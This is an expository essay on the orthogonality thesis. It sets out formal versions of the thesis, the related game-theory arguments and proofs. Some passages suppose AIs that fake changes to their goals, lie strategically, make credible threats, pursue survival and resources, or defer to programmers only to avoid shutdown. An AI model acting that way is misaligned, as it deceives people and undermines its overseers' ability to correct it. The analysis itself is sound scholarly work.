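# The orthogonality thesis: formal statements and what they show about the likely goals of AI

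## The orthogonality thesis and the conclusion it is used to support

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), is roughly that a system's intelligence and its ultimate aims are separate matters, so a very intelligent machine could have a good aim, a bad one or a pointless one. Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, and most of its defenders and critics still start from there. People who worry about advanced AI often use the thesis to argue that such AI will probably be dangerous unless somebody takes care over its goals. The thesis and that conclusion are different claims, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

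### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a final goal of almost any kind could "in principle" go with "more or less any level of intelligence". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", so moving along one axis doesn't change the position on the other.

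Bostrom's "more or less" allows exceptions, and he gives a few. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult, will not function as an intelligent being. These are corner cases, and none of them rules out a brilliant agent with a cruel or silly goal.

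"Possible agents" covers every agent that could exist, whether or not anyone would ever build it. Bostrom remarks that all human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, where the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours.

"In principle" is the hedge readers most often drop, and Bostrom explains it in a footnote. The thesis implies that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Something can be logically possible and still extremely unlikely, such as a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row.

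### The terms, with paperclips

The standard example is the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom uses the example to show how arbitrary a goal could be, not to predict what will happen.

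In this literature, an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals. Armstrong's working test for a goal looks only at behaviour and doesn't require an inner life. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. Words like "want" are shorthand for this kind of pattern.

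Intelligence here means what Bostrom calls instrumental rationality, or skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It does not depend on whether the ends are good, so the paperclip maximizer would be unintelligent only if it were bad at getting paperclips. Some people use the word more broadly, and several objections to the thesis depend on that broader meaning. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was not a superintelligence by this definition, because it was good only at chess.

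A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The maximizer's final goal is to have more paperclips. It wants steel and electricity only instrumentally, and it would switch from steel to plastic if that gave it more paperclips. In Armstrong's human example, someone holds a gun to your head and your final goal becomes not getting shot. Whatever the gunman orders becomes your instrumental goal, which you may pursue in minute detail, though the gun has not changed how intelligent you are.

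Final goals often appear in the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the maximizer the number is the count of paperclips. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent weights each number by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Say that running the present factory yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, while rebuilding it yields 5,000 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The expected utilities are 1,000 and 2,000, so the maximizer rebuilds. Now let U count grains of sand on a beach instead. The method of forecasting and the arithmetic stay exactly as they were, and only the choices change. If a programmer built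 an AI to this pattern, Armstrong notes, the thesis would be trivially true of it, because any U would fit. But many agents don't follow the pattern. Neural networks and human beings have no separate slot where the goal sits.

A reward signal is a number that a learning system receives after it acts, and training adjusts the system to collect more reward. A trainer might reward a robot for every paperclip that a sensor registers. The reward comes from outside the system and may not match what the designers meant. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to game-playing systems that collected reward by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended.

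*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) defines a misaligned AI as one that pursues goals humans do not desire. A benign goal is one whose competent pursuit would not seriously harm people. A misaligned AI can have a benign goal. For example, an AI that cared only about composing bad limericks, and needed hardly any resources to do it, would be misaligned but fairly harmless.

### The belief that intelligence brings morality

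Bostrom's thesis was a reply to the belief, which many people find natural, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become moral on its own. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) traces this family of ideas back to Socrates, who thought that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that no one does wrong knowingly, and to Kant, who grounded moral agency in rationality. Everyday experience also seems to support the belief. In a short summary of his paper, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, and that most outstanding researchers left and spoke out, in contrast to much of the German population.

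Armstrong lists scientists as opposing examples, including the vindictive Newton, the amoral rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, and a few, such as the physicist Philipp Lenard, whose behaviour he considers evil. Neither list proves much, because both consist of chosen cases and cover only humans, who share an evolutionary history that an AI need not share.

Armstrong calls the opposing view Convergence. On this view, all superintelligences that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of goals people have now. He names two authors who had argued for something like it.

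András Kornai's *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014) builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Gewirth argues that any agent that can reason and acts on purpose must regard its ends as good, at least by its own lights. It cannot act without freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. But its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes, and other agents have the same ground. Consistency then commits it to the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires it to act in accord with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. If the argument is sound, an intelligent machine that rejects morality contradicts itself, whatever its utility function. Kornai compares this with squaring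 the circle, which no amount of intelligence makes possible.

Kornai writes that Gewirth's argument would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" if someone can show it to be free of error, and then only for machines able to follow it. He does not claim that it is sound, and proposes checking it by turning it into a formally verified proof. He has two worries that a proof would not settle. A machine might not recognise humans as agents with purposes, and contradiction is a weak deterrent, since people routinely live with inconsistent commitments. Similarly, a defender of the thesis would say that a paperclip maximizer could follow every line of Gewirth's proof and not be moved by it unless the inconsistency led to fewer paperclips.

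Mark Waser's *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009) summarises a claim he first argued in a 2008 paper, that ethical action is an attractor for intelligent systems with goals, meaning a state they tend to settle into once they get near it. He argues that humans behave badly only because they lack enough foresight and intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), found the claim plausible for societies whose members have roughly equal abilities. Where one group is vastly more capable, he expected ethical behaviour within each group and exploitation of the weaker by the stronger. Waser replied underneath that slavery ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation. Goertzel answered that slavery was not an example of what he meant, because enslaved people never had drastically lower abilities.

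I think Goertzel has the stronger argument on the evidence they exchanged, because a superintelligence among humans is the unequal case. Even where Waser's argument works, it gives the machine a reason to cooperate but not a moral final goal. Armstrong points out that an AI that cooperates because doing so serves its goals would stop cooperating once that was no longer true.

Two years before Bostrom's paper, Joshua Fox and Shulman (2010) considered whether intelligence would make a machine kind in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. A machine might be kind because kindness is useful to it, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They found each reason either insufficient or unlikely to arise in highly intelligent AI without deliberate design.

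Defenders of the thesis can accept that a superintelligence might be better than humans at moral reasoning. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could do ethics better than humans so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its original motivations would still be up to its designers. Dung also separates moral ability from motivation. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions while its only final goal was to make paperclips. The thesis is about what an agent cares about, which is separate from what it knows about morality unless, as some philosophers believe, knowing what is right necessarily motivates.

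The older belief has not gone away. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In one, 362 people in the UK read about a human or an AI whose intelligence suddenly increased. The text defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. Participants still rated the agent as more concerned to avoid harm, help others and be fair after the increase, and the shift was about twice as large for the AI (an effect size of 1.07) as for the human (0.56). In a related study, however, a jump in intelligence did not make the AI seem less dangerous. Survey answers about a fictional machine are thin evidence of what people would believe after reflection, but they do suggest that people outside philosophy hold the belief the thesis opposes.

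### The argument that uses the thesis

Bostrom's own lesson in 2012 is modest. "We cannot blithely assume", he concludes, that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence or humility. Armstrong likewise says that the relevance for AI designers is mainly a warning, that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. Others state something much stronger. Salib and Goldstein, for instance, write that human-level AI systems will be misaligned "by default". The informal argument for a conclusion of that kind goes roughly like this:

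1. People will probably build AI that is highly intelligent, in the sense of being very good at reaching whatever goals it has.
2. More or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal.
3. So the fact that an AI is highly intelligent gives no reason to expect its final goal to be benign. *(The orthogonality thesis is supposed to carry this step.)*
4. Few of the final goals that an AI could have are benign.
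5. So capable AI will probably not have benign goals unless someone makes it so.

The claim that few goals are benign usually relies on a companion thesis, instrumental convergence. This thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. By this reasoning, even a goal as mundane as making paperclips can become a threat.

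The orthogonality thesis is about which AIs could exist, but it is used to support a conclusion about which AIs people are likely to build. Armstrong himself points out that a specific team will build the first advanced AIs, using specific methods and with specific goals in mind, and will probably be aiming at a narrow target in the space of goals. The team may hit the target, miss it, or hit it and realise later that it was the wrong one. The possibility of a paperclip maximizer does not show which of these outcomes is likely. Dung, who defends the thesis, also says that it leaves open how hard it is to give an advanced AI acceptable goals.

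Bostrom also writes that building a superintelligence that values nothing but the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" than building one with human-like values. That would help the argument if it were true, but it is a claim about engineering that does not follow from the thesis, and Bostrom distinguishes the two in a footnote.

Some critics answer that a thesis about mere possibility is too trivial to bear on risk. Defenders have also stated stronger versions, some of which come much closer to the conclusion and are correspondingly harder to prove. So readers can't judge the argument until they know which precise version of the thesis is true and whether that version supports the conclusion.

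## Writing the thesis as a precise claim

The plainest way to make Bostrom's sentence precise is to write it in the notation of logic. Let G(*a*) be the final goal of an agent *a*, and let I(*a*) be its intelligence on some scale. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The thesis then becomes

∀*g* ∀*n* ∃*a*: G(*a*) = *g* and I(*a*) ≥ *n*

In its existence form, the thesis is that for every goal *g* and every intelligence level *n*, there is an agent with goal *g* and intelligence at least *n*.

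That line involves four choices. The first is the set of agents that *a* ranges over, which could be every agent that logic permits, every agent that could exist in the physical universe, or only the agents that people could build. The second is the set of goals that *g* ranges over, and every defensible version leaves out a few goals. The third is to omit the environment, so the claim doesn't depend on where the agent is. The fourth is to use ∃, which means only that such an agent exists, regardless of how much computing it needs or how likely anyone is to make it. Changing any of these choices gives a different thesis, and people have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for nearly all of them.

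The claim is worded as "at least *n*" because, as Armstrong points out, it is always possible to make an agent stupider, so only the high end of the scale is disputed. The wording also avoids Bostrom's exception for systems too small to hold a complicated goal.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. With ∀*g* before ∃*a*, each goal may have its own agent. Putting ∃*a* first would make the much stronger claim that a single agent can take on any goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where we can construct an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The existence form doesn't require switching, so it could hold even if every agent's goal were fixed for life.

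To refute the existence form, someone would have to name a goal and a level of intelligence and show that no possible agent combines them. Showing that nearly all highly intelligent agents are kind would not refute it, because a single highly intelligent paperclip maximizer satisfies the formula for that goal. Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, identifies a further ambiguity in "possible". It could mean that nobody knows of a proof or physical law that ties motivation tightly to intelligence, which is trivially true, or that no such law exists, which could turn out to be false. Cooper notes that any given law of nature would have seemed wildly improbable to someone guessing at it long before its discovery.

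### Which goals to leave out

Armstrong defends a restricted version of the thesis: high-intelligence "agents can exist having more or less any final goals", as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He considers only which combinations of goals and intelligence can exist. He doesn't try to show that the two can "freely vary" in any dynamic sense, which he thinks would be hard to define.

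Goals other than a direct wish to be less efficient can also refer to the agent's intelligence. An agent may want to impress people who want it to be much less efficient, which indirectly gives it the same goal. Another agent may want to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. If we treat the agent as such a system, its goal is to prove a statement that a smarter version of itself could not. Making the agent smarter doesn't help, because the goal then refers to a still smarter version with a different unprovable statement. So we can't hold this goal fixed while increasing the agent's intelligence.

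Armstrong also excludes goals too complex to store or check, but not goals that are logically impossible to achieve. In a footnote he allows an agent whose goal is to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Such an agent would soon realise that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent, and it could keep trying. Armstrong's thesis is only about which goals an agent can have, not whether it can achieve them.

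If defenders of the orthogonality thesis may exclude any goal that turns out not to fit with high intelligence, the thesis becomes true by definition. A reader made this objection in the discussion under *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. The reader's example was an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Defenders tend to say that such preferences don't count as a goal, and the reader expected that a better understanding of intelligence would rule out other goals as well. Yudkowsky answered that the arguments that depend on the thesis still hold if we consider only agents without circular preferences, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible. That is a fair answer for circular preferences, but in general defenders should list the excluded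 goals before the argument starts and check that the list doesn't include the goals people worry about.

Bostrom has slightly changed how he qualifies the thesis. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares his paper with his later book and notes that the book no longer calls the constraints on the thesis "weak", though it reaches the same conclusion about the independence of intelligence and motivation.

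Armstrong uses a second wording for agents that people could build. He concedes that his arguments cannot prove the restricted thesis for those agents, and falls back on what he describes as a still weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what final goals an agent could have. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but argues that the phrase reads more naturally as saying that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any set of motivations. The words "could have" favour the first reading, but a reader who remembers only "extremely little constraint" will take it as a claim about probability, which Armstrong didn't argue for.

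### How much a goal costs

The existence form would be true even if the only intelligent paperclip maximizers were convoluted designs that needed a thousand times the computing power of any other agent. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes a weak form, which is the existence form for tractable goals, from a strong form. Under the strong form, an intelligent agent that pursues a goal involves "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

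He explains this with rich aliens who offer to pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. We would remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to better factories. The strong form is that an agent which simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as we would be for pay. In symbols,

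∀*g* ∀*a* ∃*b*: G(*b*) = *g* and R(*b*) ≤ R(*a*) and S(*b*, *g*) ≥ S(*a*, *g*)

where R is the amount of computing an agent uses and S(*x*, *g*) is how well agent *x* does at *g* when it has every incentive to try. Agent *a* has the incentive because somebody pays it, and agent *b* because *g* is its final goal. This is the efficiency form.

The efficiency form would be false if, for instance, a paperclip maximizer needed a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this made it worse at planning than the paid agent, which would have no such defect. Yudkowsky counts problems of this kind against the thesis, because "difficulty of the goal" covers only the search for actions in the outside world. The efficiency form would also fail if it were especially hard for an agent to ensure that it keeps wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wants them.

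Some goals are hard for everyone. Yudkowsky's examples include making a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the whole universe, come out as zero as often as possible, and making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. We couldn't do either however much we were paid, and the efficiency form allows that an agent that wanted them would do no better. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

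Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, puts the strong form in terms of the length of computer code. Let K be the length of the shortest program for something. The program for an agent with intelligence *n* and goal *g* should then have a length of about

K(*n*) + K(*g*) + a constant

Suppose that the planning and forecasting parts take 10,000,000 bits and a description of paperclips takes 2,000. Under the efficiency form, the whole agent should need a little over 10,002,000 bits. If the shortest working paperclip maximizer needed 15,000,000, the efficiency form would be false, though the existence form would still hold. Taylor adds that code length would influence how likely such an agent is. In the theory of prediction she has in mind, each extra bit halves a program's probability before any evidence comes in. But that theory is about programs drawn blindly, and AI developers don't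 choose programs that way, so we can't infer from the efficiency form alone what they will build.

Taylor rejects the strong form, but she also rejects what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She thinks parts of an agent's values change as it gets smarter, but that agents don't all end up with the same values. So someone can deny the efficiency form without having to accept Convergence.

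Yudkowsky suggested in the same discussion that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, on which the efficiency ratio approaches 1 as systems become more sophisticated. He didn't think the gap between the two standards would be a catastrophe for an AI with good values. In his rough model, two projects compete and the more productive one wins, with productivity varying at random by a factor of about two. A 5% handicap then lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%, though the loss grows if there are more competitors or if luck averages out over time. Anyone stating the efficiency form should say which standard they mean, because proving one does not prove the other.

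### Whether the environment matters

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use the words "strong" and "weak" for something else entirely. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Their strong thesis is that the two are compatible in any environment. If E is an environment, the strong thesis is

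∀E ∀*g* ∀*n* ∃*a*: in E, *a* keeps goal *g* and I(*a*) ≥ *n*

This form of the thesis covers every environment and does not concern how much computation an agent needs. A writer who says "strong orthogonality is false" may therefore mean that a paperclip maximizer would reason inefficiently, which denies Yudkowsky's version, or that it would give up its goal around certain other agents, which denies the version in Miller and colleagues. Either claim could be true without the other.

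The counterexample in their paper is a game between an AI and a person called Alice, who moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The AI wants her to play Nice and promises a reward if she does. But a promise is not very convincing if everyone can see that you will have no reason to keep it. The payoffs below are invented and assume an AI that cares only about paperclips.

| What happens | Paperclips | Alice's gain |
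|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 20 | 0 |
| Alice plays Nice and the AI pays the reward | 70 | 10 |
| Alice plays Nice and the AI breaks its promise | 100 | −5 |

Once Alice has played Nice, the AI can pay and have 70 paperclips or refuse and have 100, so it refuses. Alice can work this out in advance, so she plays Mean, and the AI ends up with 20. Both would have preferred that Alice play Nice and the AI pay.

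Now suppose the AI can rewrite its own utility function, and Alice can see the result. It adds a penalty that makes breaking a promise as bad as losing 50 paperclips. After Alice plays Nice, refusing is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and paying is worth 70, so the AI will pay. Any penalty above 30 would have the same effect. Alice sees that it will pay and plays Nice, and the AI ends up with 70 paperclips instead of 20. That is better by its original standard, which counts only paperclips, so a pure paperclip maximizer has a good reason to stop being one.

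Alice must be able to see the change. If she believes with probability *p* that the AI really has the penalty, playing Nice is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to her, so Nice beats Mean only when *p* is more than one third. The AI would do even better by faking the change, since it would then get 100. Others will therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to make their code easier to inspect. They list three conditions for such self-modification: the AI expects the change to score better on its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

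Threats work the same way. Suppose that punishing Alice for playing Mean would leave the AI with 10 fewer paperclips. Alice knows that the AI would have no reason to punish her afterwards, unless it has visibly given itself a desire to carry out threats. So the changes need not make the AI nicer. An AI might also make itself strongly averse to accepting less than $80 when splitting $100, so that the other party settles for $20.

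The AI would not simply become honest either, because being able to lie can reduce its losses. Miller and colleagues imagine it defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is weak destroys it, one who knows that it is strong leaves it alone, and one who can't tell raids the fields. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce strength whenever it can, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence and destroys the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, its announcements tell the attacker nothing, and the attacker always raids the fields. If the loss is 100 for the castle and 10 for the fields, the expected loss is 50 for the AI that can't lie and 10 for the AI that can.

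The idea that an agent might change its goals to win trust predates 2020. Bostrom's 2012 paper mentions an agent that makes keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and lets others verify that it has done so. Both that paper and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treat such changes as an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their examples could count against that rule instead of against orthogonality. They count them against orthogonality because in most of their cases, whether the AI chooses to change its goal depends on how intelligent it is.

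That choice is open to question. An agent with great intelligence and a pure paperclip goal does exist in Alice's world until it rewrites itself. The rewrite counts against the thesis only if the thesis requires the pairing to last. The formula above includes the word "keeps" for that reason, but Armstrong expressly declined to defend a claim about change over time. Even if the pairing must last, the AI would keep its goal and its intelligence if the designers had locked its code. It would get 20 paperclips instead of 70, but the thesis would still hold because ∃ requires only one such agent.

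How far this goes depends on the environment, and Miller and colleagues consider three kinds. In one, the AI is by far the most powerful agent and need not worry about how others treat it, so it keeps its original goal and every form of the thesis is unaffected. This case alone is enough to protect their weak thesis, and with it the existence form, from their argument.

In another kind of environment, a few other agents are powerful enough to matter to the AI. The AI will probably change its goals somewhat, and the changes will depend on how intelligent it is. This is a problem for any claim that intelligence gives no information about goals, and for the every-environment form, though an agent with locked code could still keep its goals. The first advanced AIs might be in this position with their own programmers. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximizer gives equal weight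 to its programmers' desires because it expects them to switch it off otherwise. So a team that could build an AI with a given goal might still find that the AI didn't keep it.

The last kind of environment is hyper-competitive. Many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, being slightly less competitive means death, and the AIs do not coordinate to limit the competition. Let *p* be the share of an AI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, with 1 − *p* left for things like paperclips. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, an AI with *p* = 0.6 dies out among neighbours with *p* = 0.7, and those die out among neighbours with *p* = 0.8, until *p* is close to 1. Locking an AI's code doesn't help, because an agent that sticks to its paperclips doesn't survive, so the every-environment form fails. The surviving AIs might even have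 nearly the same utility function, though Miller and colleagues are less sure about that because the best utility function could differ from place to place. They also note that AIs able to enforce an agreement might cap *p* and keep much of what they originally cared about.

None of this bears on the efficiency form, which is about how hard it is to reason about how to achieve a goal. The paperclip maximizer in the crowded universe may plan as well as any other agent, but it loses because of how the others treat it.

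### What people could build

The existence form ranges over all possible agents, and most of those are of no practical interest. Let B be the set of agents that people could build. The buildable form is

if ∃*a* in B with I(*a*) ≥ *n*, then ∀*g* ∃*b* in B: G(*b*) = *g* and I(*b*) ≥ *n*

The thesis is that if people can build an AI of a given intelligence, they could build one at least that intelligent with almost any goal. The claim is conditional, so it is not a prediction that anyone will succeed. Armstrong argues for it first at human level and then for superintelligence. He calls the exact opposite Incompleteness, the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have. Convergence, the view that only a small set of goals is possible, is a much stronger claim than is needed to deny the thesis.

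One kind of AI might well be limited in the goals it can have without making the existence form false. Arbital mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can only care about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and could not easily be altered to care about making huge diamonds in the world. The existence form still holds for diamonds because some other design could care about making them. But if every design people could build shared AIXI-tl's limit, the buildable form would be false for diamonds.

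Yudkowsky adds three refinements, which are about methods of development. Let M be the set of methods that are feasible for humans.

- **Implementation dependence** is the claim that M has enough variety to yield both AIs with the values we would want and AIs without them. In symbols, there are *m* and *m′* in M such that *m* yields an aligned AI and *m′* yields a misaligned one.
- **Value loadability** is the claim that at least one method leaves a free choice of goal: ∃*m* in M ∀*g*, *m* can yield an advanced agent with goal *g*.
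- **Pragmatic inevitability** is the claim that there is some goal *g* such that almost every *m* in M yields an agent that behaves as if it pursues *g*, perhaps among other things.

Value loadability is stronger than the buildable form because it requires one method that works for all goals, while the buildable form allows a different method for each goal. Implementation dependence is much weaker than either. Yudkowsky puts this refinement at the core of the policy argument because it makes the problem of giving AI good values both solvable and necessary to solve.

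He treats pragmatic inevitability as the rival view, which people assume when they remark in passing that AIs will "want" this or that. He writes that implementation dependence negates such scenarios, but strictly the two views are compatible. If 98 of 100 feasible methods yield an AI bent on its own survival, one yields an aligned AI and one yields a paperclip maximizer, then both claims are true, because "almost every" allows for exceptions. The two exceptions matter only if somebody uses them.

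Dung formulates the thesis for AI trained with rewards as the claim that a system can become excellent at optimizing more or less any reward function, provided the reward is not too sparse. He leaves open whether such a wide range of reward functions could each produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Getting from this version to the buildable form also requires the premise that the reward function fixes the system's final goal, which Dung finds plausible for systems trained this way.

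### What intelligence tells you about goals

All the forms so far are about what could exist, at what cost, where, or by whose hand. The independence form is about how often things happen. It needs a population, such as all the advanced AIs that people will actually make, and a probability for each combination of goal and intelligence in it:

P(G = *g* | I = *n*) = P(G = *g*) for every *g* and *n*

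The bar means "given that". In words, learning how intelligent one of these AIs is tells you nothing about its goals.

A simplified example has three populations, each with 100 weak agents and 100 strong ones. Weak and strong are the only levels of intelligence, and every goal is either benign or not benign.

| Population | Benign among 100 weak | Benign among 100 strong | Existence form | Independence form | Correlation of strong with benign |
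|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 99 | true | false | +0.56 |
| B | 99 | 99 | true | true | 0 |
| C | 50 | 1 | true | false | −0.56 |

The existence form is true in all three because every combination occurs at least once. Even A has one strong agent whose goal is not benign, and even C has one whose goal is benign. But A and C are very different for anyone who has to share a world with strong agents.

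If we pick one of the 200 agents at random and learn that it is strong, the chance that it is benign rises from 74.5% to 99% in A, falls from 25.5% to 1% in C, and stays at 99% in B. Independence therefore holds only in B, where 99% of strong agents are benign. The independence form implies only that strong agents are exactly as dangerous as weak ones. To conclude that strong agents are dangerous, we would also need to know how dangerous the weak ones are.

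The independence form also differs from the others in that it does not imply the existence form. If every possible agent were benign, knowing that an agent was intelligent would not help you predict whether it was benign, so the independence form would be true and the existence form false. The other forms all imply the existence form, with small provisos, and the existence form implies none of them.

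| Form | Does it imply the existence form? | How it can fail while the existence form is true |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes, for goals that agents at every level could pursue for pay | Brilliant paperclip maximizers need twice the computing of other agents |
| Every-environment | Yes | A paperclip maximizer keeps its goal when alone and loses it among rivals |
| Buildable | Yes, up to the level people can reach | A mind with the goal could exist, but no human method produces one |
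| Independence | No | Populations A and C |

The name of the thesis is ambiguous. Axes at right angles, like those in Bostrom's graph, determine which points you can plot but not where the points will fall. If you plot people's heights against their weights, the axes are perpendicular, but the points slope upwards because taller people tend to be heavier. Statisticians also use "orthogonal" to describe the data themselves. If you list each variable's deviations from its average and treat the two lists as vectors, the vectors are at right angles exactly when the correlation is zero. Cooper looked up the term on a statistics question-and-answer site and found that by far the most popular answers explained it as "not correlated". Uncorrelated variables aren't always independent, but two yes-or-no properties like those in the table are independent whenever they are uncorrelated.

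Bostrom's 2012 paper also speaks of the independence of intelligence and final goals, and a later passage of his, quoted in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), calls them "independent variables". A scientist would naturally read that phrase as a statement about data, though the passage goes on to explain it as a claim about what "could" go together. Yet the 2012 paper also describes ways to predict a superintelligence's goals. We might know who will build it and what they will want it to do, or it might inherit the motives of a human brain that someone has copied into a computer. Bostrom also expects intelligent aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, because they would be products of evolution. These predictions assume that an agent's origin can bear on its goals.

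The statistical reading is still in use. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the thesis as an assumption of "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they depend on it. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may well be right about organisms, and it would be a good argument against intelligence and values being independent in a population of evolved minds. But the argument counts against the existence form only if it also shows that nothing could be intelligent without having evolved values of this kind.

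## Proving it for agents with unlimited computation

Proving the existence form requires at least one example of a highly intelligent agent for each goal. The agents needn't be practical, so the easiest proofs use agents with unlimited computation.

### A proof with finitely many histories

An agent acts *m* times and then stops. At each step it picks one of finitely many actions *x* and then receives one of finitely many observations *o*. The full record of a run, *x*₁*o*₁*x*₂*o*₂…*x*ₘ*o*ₘ, is a history, and a utility function U assigns a number to every complete history. The environment μ gives the probability μ(*o* | *h*, *x*) of observing *o* after the partial history *h* and the action *x*. A policy π specifies an action for every partial history.

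Whatever U is, some policy is best. There are finitely many histories and so finitely many policies, and a finite list of expected utilities has a largest entry. That settles existence but doesn't show how an agent would find the best policy. Backward induction does, by starting at the last step and working towards the first:

1. For every complete history *h*, set V(*h*) = U(*h*).
2. For every history *h* that is one step shorter, and every action *x*, compute Q(*h*, *x*) = Σ μ(*o* | *h*, *x*) × V(*hxo*). The sum runs over the observations *o*, and *hxo* is *h* followed by *x* and *o*.
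3. Choose the *x* with the highest Q, and set V(*h*) to that value.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 for shorter and shorter histories until none is left.

No policy can do better. This follows by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, V(*h*) is the highest expected value any policy can achieve. Suppose this also holds with *k* steps left. With *k* + 1 steps left, a policy must begin with some action *x*, and its expected value after each observation *o* is at most V(*hxo*). Its expected value from *h* is therefore at most Q(*h*, *x*), which is at most V(*h*). The policy that the procedure finds achieves exactly V(*h*), so the claim holds for *k* + 1 steps and therefore for the whole run. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because an average of Q values can't exceed the largest.

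U appears only in line 1 and only has to assign a number to each history. The rest of the procedure is the same for every goal.

For example, action 1 has a 90% chance of giving 10 paperclips and otherwise gives none, and it never gives meals. Action 2 always gives 2 paperclips and 7 meals.

| Goal | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 2 | Action 1 |
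| Meals | 0 | 7 | Action 2 |
| Paperclips plus meals | 9 | 9 | Either |
| As few paperclips as possible | −9 | −2 | Action 2 |

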